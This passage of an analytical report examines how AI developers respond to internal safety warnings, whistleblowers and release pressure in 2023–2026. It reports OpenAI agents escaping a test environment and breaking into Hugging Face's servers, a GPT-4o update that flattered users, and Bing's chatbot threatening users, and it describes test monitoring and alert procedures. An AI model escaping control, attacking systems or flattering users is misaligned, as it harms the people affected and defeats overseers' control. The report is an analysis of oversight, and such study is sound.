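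A company that meant to cheat would make the same promise, so its statements can't show whether it would keep it. That may be why, as Nolan reports, experts think the companies want neutral, government-backed verification that applies the same rules to all of them. Verification would expose a company that broke its promise, and penalties would discourage it from doing so. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned another obstacle, antitrust law, since rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking it.

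The claim that nobody can slow down alone does not hold for every kind of delay. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In the race model, too, a company with a lead can give up some of it to take precautions without any agreement. The signatories had in mind a longer slowdown that would use up any lead.

Three Anthropic employees described the pressure to move quickly. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets brief attention after a problem "before it's right back to the race again". Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous but had seen it pressure developers to cut corners.

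These comments are valuable because they come from inside the companies, but only 70 signatories left one, and people who volunteer a comment on such a statement are probably more worried than their colleagues. The commenters also attribute the pressure to competition in general, and the three just quoted don't mention anything an executive told them.

### Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

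Some critics think that executives warn of catastrophe because it helps their companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future disasters, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control their creations.

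Kayser-Bril points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then did not observe it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The order of events fits his account, but he offers no internal document showing that executives intended this outcome, and governments had other reasons to want lighter rules.

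Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, makes nearly the opposite accusation. According to the Future of Life Institute, he thinks some large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those smaller competitors, so he also has an interest. Warnings could both weaken rules on present harms and encourage expensive rules on future ones. But if critics accept any change in regulation as proof of a self-interested motive, no evidence could count against their theory.

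People who think the danger is real reply that telling customers a product may kill them is an odd way to sell it. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. Most heads of the largest technology companies have not spread alarm about AI, as they would all be expected to if it were good for business. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level, and Zuckerberg described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk.

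Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman published his fears in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Altman's tone softened as OpenAI grew, which is hard to explain if alarm sells products. It is easier to explain if alarm helped a young company attract researchers and donors and later became awkward.

The political response to the July incidents gives Kayser-Bril's theory little support. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), cited them as a reason for mandatory rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published in September, lawmakers behind three state laws said AI agents' recent behaviour should serve as a warning shot.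 These statements concerned a danger that had already occurred, so discussing it did not distract from present harm.

Executives' positions on rules that would burden their own companies are better evidence of sincerity than their tone, and these positions differ between companies. The institute's reviewers judged Anthropic's engagement with policy generally positive, criticized OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill, and found Google largely uncooperative. This evidence is still imperfect, because a company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule would cost its rivals more.

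David Krueger, one of the reviewers, makes the opposite complaint to Kayser-Bril's. He welcomed the chief executives' gestures towards a slowdown but said in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index that they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

Staff may judge an executive's warning by what they think motivates it, although the motive doesn't determine whether the danger exists. If an engineer believes her chief executive talks about catastrophe to impress politicians, another speech on the subject gives her no reason to look more closely at an odd result in her work. She might take the speech more seriously if the same executive had once delayed a launch.

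### What staff hear

All ten statements in the table were public, and executives choose public words with investors, regulators, courts and journalists in mind. Staff also hear executives at company meetings, read their messages and see whom they promote. The private messages that reach outsiders are a poor sample, because people leak dramatic messages, such as OpenAI's "code red" memo of December 2025, more often than routine ones.

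Neither of the two large collections measured executives' internal messages or compared them with what employees reported afterwards. De and colleagues used only documents from company websites. The institute asked companies 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, but not about what leaders tell staff about rivals or hazards.

A developer could make that comparison itself, because it has dated copies of every message to all staff and a log of every problem its testers raise. Researchers could classify what each message is about without seeing the log, then check whether testers raised fewer doubtful results in the week after a message about a rival than after one about hazards. They would need to allow for launches, which affect both the messages and the number of tests. It would be more convincing to vary the order in which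 teams receive two versions of a routine message.

The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" offer a little evidence that staff pay attention to what their leaders say in public. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment by agreeing with the company's position that humans should stay in control of AI development. Stephanie Chan of Google cited Hassabis's support for being able to slow down. Laura Weidinger, also at Google, responded to optimists, who often compare AI to electricity. She wrote that if AI really will change the world as much as electricity did, "we better be intentional about how it is introduced".

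## How staff warnings and safety teams have fared at AI developers

What happened to colleagues who raised safety concerns gives staff some idea of how they would fare if they did the same. The best-known early cases at OpenAI date from 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led, less than a year after promising it a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right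 On Its First Try* (2026). In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### A warning that reached the executives

Two years later, two OpenAI employees emailed the company's top executives to warn that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), republished by Business Standard. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. According to a summary published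 with the article, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly when people reported problems.

In July 2026, months after the emails, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, broke into Hugging Face's servers and attacked other organizations.

The newspaper saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the employees raised the concern beforehand. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is based on what anonymous employees told reporters. The emails don't show whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents.

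The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives replied and gave a reason. Most of the experiments on reporting deal with the risk that a worried employee will say nothing. Here two employees reported a problem to people who could act on it, but those people gave more weight to a release date. A friendlier climate or an anonymous hotline would probably not have helped. A rule against starting any test without monitoring might have, much as NASA's written limit on crosswinds stopped a launch the day before Challenger's.

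The emails also can't show how often OpenAI acted on other warnings. Like the disaster investigators, reporters usually look for rejected warnings only after an accident.

The same article describes warnings from independent security researchers outside the company. They found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other weaknesses that could have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. The researchers didn't work at OpenAI, so fear of losing their jobs there can't explain what happened to their warnings. OpenAI may have given the reports low priority, or may have missed them among many worthless bug reports.

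David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in the autumn, blamed the pace of launches. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop for the worst problems and still hurry past smaller ones. Few people have seen as many launches from the inside as Robinson, but his overall judgement is harder to check than the emails.

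### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026) relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job.

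An OpenAI spokesperson responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to Constantin's article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides seem to agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team.

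Constantin objects to the change because no single team now sees all the findings. One specialist might find that a model is moderately good at breaking into servers, and another that it is moderately good at getting around restrictions. Each result might be acceptable by itself, but a model with both abilities could do what OpenAI's agents did in July. Somebody has to consider the results together before the release decision.

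Independence is another reason to keep safety staff separate from product groups. A safety specialist inside a product group may depend on its manager for her workload, bonus and promotion. Many of the Boeing employees who checked the company's work on the regulator's behalf felt undue pressure. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

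On the other hand, a specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about an odd result over lunch, while a separate team may not learn of it until the finished report. She can then ask for a change when it would take a day rather than a month. She will also understand the work better, and engineers may find it easier to tell a colleague about a mistake than to tell an inspector. Separation also suits a safety team less than it suited the newspapers' web units, because a safety team has to influence what the engineers build.

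Who the specialists report to probably matters more than where they sit. If they all report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, she can set their priorities and combine their findings, and the company might get most of the benefits of both arrangements. If product or research managers control their time and pay, sharing a superior will help much less. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who writes the combined assessment of a model, and whether that person can delay its release, than from the word "disbanded".

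The timing looks suspicious but is weak evidence. Companies usually plan a reorganization for weeks, so OpenAI may have decided on this one before its agents escaped.

### The dismissal of three safety employees

On 12 September 2026, Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. This chronology comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers.

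Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they acted outside their jobs. The table combines the letter with what they have said elsewhere about their dismissals.

| Employee | Job | Conduct in question | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. |
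| **Balesni** | Seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
| **Wang** | Helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her old access to the inbox. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. |

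All three also denied telling The Information, a news site, about plans for models that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own work.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers and wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but did not specify what each person had done. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

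OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, two of whom had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. The two accounts of why they were fired conflict, but both could be partly right if the three broke a written rule that their colleagues broke every week with their managers' knowledge. To find out whether OpenAI enforced its policy selectively, an investigator would need to know who else had shared similar material and what happened to them.

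Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Here too, outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues.

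For the staff who remain, not knowing whether the dismissals were justified may matter as much as whether they were. An engineer might stand to lose $2 million in shares she hasn't yet received if she is fired. If she thinks a call to an outside evaluator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting her fired, its expected cost is $2,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 1 in 50, the expected cost is $40,000, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month before. They had a stake in saying so, but the written rules they requested on contact with outside safety organizations would help whether or not the dismissals were justified, because an engineer who knows the rules can follow them.

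They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organizations whose staff would assess its work from inside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they would not have the employee-level access that Anthropic, and later OpenAI, had pledged.

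### Evidence from other developers

The most prominent warning from Anthropic's staff in 2026 was the resignation letter that Jacob Coxon posted in September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His letter drew more than 100 million views, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and three senators who had disagreed about AI then backed the same bill. Other lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." In October, New York's city council invited Coxon to testify alongside AI companies, and its speaker urged other whistleblowers to come forward, according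 to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

According to news reports, Coxon warned about the race to build more powerful AI and about the technology escaping human control. No manager could resolve concerns that broad by allowing ten more days of tests. His case is therefore better evidence of how politicians respond to an insider's warning than of how Anthropic handles a report of a particular fault. For such reports, Anthropic promised in 2024 to let staff anonymously notify the officer in charge of its scaling policy if they thought the company was violating it. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

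At Google DeepMind, current and former researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish papers that could help rivals or make its Gemini models look bad. Such limits restrict one way of warning outsiders, though they may have little effect on what staff tell their managers. Two former employees of xAI told The Verge in early 2026 that the company neglected safety. Meta's best-documented recent case concerns WhatsApp rather than its AI models. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued in 2025, alleging that Meta had ignored security flaws and retaliated against him for reporting them. Meta denied the allegations and said he had performed poorly.

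These are allegations by individuals, but *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes an older report, commissioned by the US government, that found significant safety concerns among workers at several leading AI companies. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The workers who agreed to talk may not have been typical, so the report can't show what share of staff had these concerns.

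Most of the cases here involve OpenAI, but it does not necessarily treat warnings worse than other developers do. Complaints become public only if employees are willing to speak and reporters are interested, and the July incident gave reporters a strong reason to look at OpenAI. The three people OpenAI fired praised its earlier culture of open disagreement and said that 394 of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". A company whose staff never complain in public may handle problems well, or its staff may keep bad news to themselves, as Nokia's middle managers did. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be a better way to compare developers if every developer asked the same questions.

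Successful warnings are harder to find because they leave fewer traces. Kokotajlo's refusal is an exception, but OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after the press had reported on them. The case is therefore better evidence that publicity works than that internal channels do.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law in California protects employees who report a violation of the law. That was little use to the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, whose fears mostly concerned things that were legal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly fills the gap. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in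 damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause for her belief and must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. She must also be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts could read that phrase to cover most people who work on safety or security, or only part of the safety team. An engineer in a product group who gets one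 odd result in forty runs may not know whether she is covered.

SB 53 also shifts part of the burden of proof to the company when an employee sues over her dismissal. She must first show that her report probably contributed to it. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. If a judge thinks there is only a 60 percent chance of that, the company should lose, because the standard requires much more than a bare likelihood. SB 53 does not change the burden of proof in a release meeting, which is the kind of burden Challenger's engineers faced.

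Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports and responses to directors and officers every quarter. The last requirement addresses a failure before the Challenger accident, when the objection did not get past middle managers. But LawAI points out that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, while they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore lose her legal protection if the company finds out who she is.

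The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives chose recipients whom the law covers, but to claim protection they might have had to show reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring could lead to a disaster on the scale the law describes. Claiming protection would be easier if the monitoring also broke OpenAI's published safety framework. Large developers must follow their frameworks, so a breach violates the law, and any employee may report it to the authorities.

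SB 53 would not clearly protect Korbak if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures. It might protect any of the three dismissed employees if OpenAI fired them for warning superiors of a catastrophic danger. LawAI adds that evaluators themselves have no protection from retaliation, and that the state's penalty for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee can also sue for damages.

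Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments removed contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's other rules from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, so a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. That excludes most near misses, which companies could learn from with the least harm.

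SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had originally opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California was still deciding how to implement the law in November, and Ziosi (2026, *Trust but Verify*) expects its choices to influence AI rules well beyond the state. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the federal proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers.

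### Threat, optimism or the calendar

The research on framing and threats suggests two explanations for these events. OpenAI's leaders may have tightened control in response to an external threat, as the threat-rigidity thesis predicts, or optimism may have made warnings seem unimportant. A simpler explanation is that the company was in a hurry.

Schedule pressure best fits the account of the two employees' emails. Executives reportedly answered with a release date, and nothing in the account suggests that they called the models safe or mentioned a rival. But a rival's progress may have set that date. Boeing's schedule for the 737 MAX was tight because Airbus was taking its customers, and OpenAI had sent staff its "code red" memo in December 2025, some months before its agents escaped. If a rival did set the release date, the threat affected the tests through schedule pressure, and the two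 explanations are not really alternatives.

The dismissals look more like tightening control. They followed an embarrassing failure, they concerned the flow of information to outsiders, and the three employees say the rules they worked under changed. Staw and his colleagues expected leaders of a threatened organization to restrict information and insist on formal procedures. The fit is weaker than it seems, however, because the threat came from OpenAI's own agents, and the 1981 paper predicts that groups which blame their own failings will argue more openly and obey their leaders less. Robinson's article and the employees' letter match that prediction. Since the theory can explain both the crackdown and the revolt, neither is strong evidence for it. OpenAI says it was enforcing a confidentiality policy, which would explain the dismissals without any theory of threat.

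The reorganization and the use of outside assessors are harder to classify. Splitting a team by subject spreads responsibility, but having every specialist report to one person concentrates it. Inviting four outside organizations gives the company more sources of information, which a rigid organization would be expected to avoid, but the detailed protocols also give the company more control over what the assessors see.

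Optimism has the least direct support of the three. The closest evidence is Robinson's criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. This practice can make an unexplained test result seem like something to fix later. But optimism would mostly work by stopping people from raising concerns in the first place, so the public record would contain few examples even if it were the most important of the three.

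Better evidence could separate the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| What to observe | Control tightening | Optimism | Schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When warnings fail** | After a public failure or a rival's advance, even with no launch planned | After good results and praise | In the weeks before a launch |
| **Why they fail** | Staff lose access to meetings, data or outside contacts. | Staff or managers judge the problem to be minor. | Executives accept that the problem may be real but won't give it time. |
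| **What happens if a launch slips for an unrelated reason** | The restrictions stay in place. | The concern stays where it was, since nobody thinks it needs the time. | Staff use the extra time to deal with the concern. |

The last row describes the most useful test, a launch delayed for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the model. If a chip shortage had delayed the launch by three weeks after the two employees sent their emails, OpenAI would have had time to add monitoring without postponing the launch further. Adding it would have shown that the schedule was the obstacle, but if OpenAI still hadn't added it, the executives probably never thought monitoring was worth having, whatever they said about dates.

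The best evidence about the dismissals would be OpenAI's rules on outside contacts from before July and a record of how it treated people who broke them. If managers had approved similar conversations all spring, the rules or their enforcement changed after the incident. If the company had already dismissed people in sales or engineering for the same thing, it was probably applying an old policy.

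Companies hold most of this evidence, but SB 53 will make a little of it public. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymized and combine many reports, so they may show whether warnings are becoming more common but probably not whether they cluster before launches. A developer's directors could check for clustering, because they see the internal reports every quarter and know the launch dates.

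## How AI developers decided to release, delay or withdraw models

Before 2026, the best-known alarms inside AI companies were about rivals, and the companies responded with fast releases. In August and September 2026, OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled another after alarms about the models themselves. OpenAI's rivals, finances, models and recent history had also changed by then, so the different responses may not be due only to what executives saw as the threat.

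### Google, Microsoft and the first "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" because people might start asking a chatbot the questions they had been typing into Google. Sundar Pichai moved teams onto AI products, though he later said he had not issued the alert himself. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its ethics reviews. The presentation is unusually direct evidence that a competitor changed how much risk a company would take, because companies seldom put this in writing.

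Microsoft saw the same event as an opportunity. It had a small share of the search market and told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its Bing search engine. Satya Nadella said that a race had begun and that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days, the chatbot told a newspaper columnist to leave his wife and threatened other users. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. It said that long conversations could confuse the model, and argued that it could improve such a product only by letting the public use it.

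Microsoft had some warning, however, because users in India had complained about hostile answers during a trial the previous November. The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had started testing there without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first disputed this report, then confirmed it.

Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. According to The New York Times, two Google reviewers had recommended against the launch, and their director changed their report before it was passed on. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed.

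Google faced a threat to its search business, while Microsoft had an opportunity to take some of that business. Both released a chatbot quickly, either against the advice of the people responsible for checking it or without getting their advice. In these two cases, what the threat or opportunity was about seems to have mattered more than whether executives saw it as good or bad news.

### GPT-4o's short tests and its flattering update

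OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Altman had promised something that felt "like magic". In July, people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that the Preparedness team had about a week to test the model, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. A member of the team said the testing was squeezed but sufficient. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

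OpenAI eventually rated the model's overall risk as Medium, and its rules allowed it to release models with that rating, so a longer test might not have changed the decision. The weakness was in the process, because requiring tests before a release does not guarantee testers enough time if someone else chooses the release date.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after finishing its release, because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". But the standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it.

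That account includes no rival's launch. It is closer to what optimism would produce, because good results made a vague worry seem minor. OpenAI promised that it would be willing to block future launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the numbers were good.

### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman warned staff to expect a rough period. On 1 December he declared a "code red" in a memo that The Information and The Wall Street Journal obtained. He framed the threat as one to OpenAI's competitive position, telling staff that it was a critical time for ChatGPT, which was under pressure from Google and other rivals.

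Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily briefing. He moved people to ChatGPT and asked those responsible for improving it to hold a daily call. He wanted them to make it faster, more reliable and more personal, and to reduce unnecessary refusals. According to The Wall Street Journal, he also wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o flattering.

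A threatened company moved its staff back to its main product and postponed newer ventures, much as threat-rigidity theory would predict. None of the postponed projects reported in the press was a safety test.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had refused some employees' requests for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week, because the model had been in development for many months. Both accounts could be accurate, since a memo can lead a company to launch a model a week or two earlier even if development began long before.

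OpenAI published safety results with the model. It applied its precautions for High biological and chemical capability and concluded that the model fell short of High in cybersecurity. The published results don't show whether the testers wanted more time. Employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the product, which would not necessarily have made it safer. The memo redirected work, but there is no good evidence that it shortened the safety tests.

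OpenAI's code red may also have alarmed staff less than its name suggests. Altman said on a podcast later that month that OpenAI regarded code reds as fairly routine and expected to have one or two a year. He thought it was good to be paranoid about a competitive threat and respond quickly.

### Rules written before the results

A safety framework lets a company decide how it will respond to a test result before anyone knows the result. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. When a result crosses a threshold, testers don't have to persuade commercial managers that it matters, and executives have already agreed to wait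 for safeguards without knowing how inconvenient the delay would be.

People still have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. A company can also change which abilities it tracks. OpenAI had assessed GPT-4o for its ability to persuade people, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the abilities tracked under its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to him a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

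Three developers have also published conditions under which a rival's behaviour can loosen their own commitments.

| Developer and text | What rivals would have to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, if it confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it adds little to the overall danger, and stays more protective than the rival |
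| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures across the industry | Reconsider whether to adopt the measures itself |
| **Anthropic**, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Come close to Anthropic's capabilities without strong protections of their own | Continue, after strongly considering a pause |

The argument for such clauses is that a company achieves little by holding back a model if an equally dangerous one is already available. A counterargument is that each company can use another's conduct to justify relaxing its own rules. If three developers each relax their rules to match the less careful of the other two, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because OpenAI could meet the condition by being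 only slightly more protective.

These clauses also let framing affect a release without anyone breaking the rules. Someone has to decide, often with little information, whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Executives who have spent a month describing that rival as reckless may readily conclude that its safeguards are not.

Anthropic made the largest change in 2026. Its October 2024 policy required it to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. As an exception, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached the same capability without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Since February 2026, competitors' behaviour has been part of the main rule and determines whether Anthropic promises to pause at all.

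OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework too. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can still relax their rules, but this requirement makes it much harder to do so unnoticed.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

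The wording "cannot rule out" made uncertainty a reason to act. OpenAI's testers only had to show that their results left open whether Astra was dangerous, whereas engineers before Challenger's launch had to show that the booster would fail.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, though some reports made this sound like a complete halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

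OpenAI had already paused some of its work in July because of the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The scope and timing of the measures make it possible to partly separate the effects of the two.

| Measure | What it covered | Most likely trigger |
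|---|---|---|
| **Pause on running code or using tools with internet access** | Frontier models in research clusters | The incident, since the pause began immediately afterwards |
| **Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward** | The latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The incident |
| **Monitoring of all use with tools** | Astra only | The Astra results |
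| **Pause on activities that missed the new security rules** | Astra | The Astra results |
| **Delay to the largest planned training run** | Future versions of Astra | Either or both |

Axios reported that by the end of July, Altman had already spoken of pausing training. OpenAI had not yet run the evaluations that raised concern about Astra, so the threshold did not cause that pause. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have applied the threshold as strictly a month later if its agents had never broken into anything.

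The post of 18 August also supports part of the warning that the two OpenAI employees had given executives. OpenAI acknowledged that, before the incident, it had monitored mainly the runs it considered riskiest, and not every run that used tools. It now wanted an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and OpenAI's acceptance of this substantial, continuing expense is better evidence of a change than an alarmed announcement.

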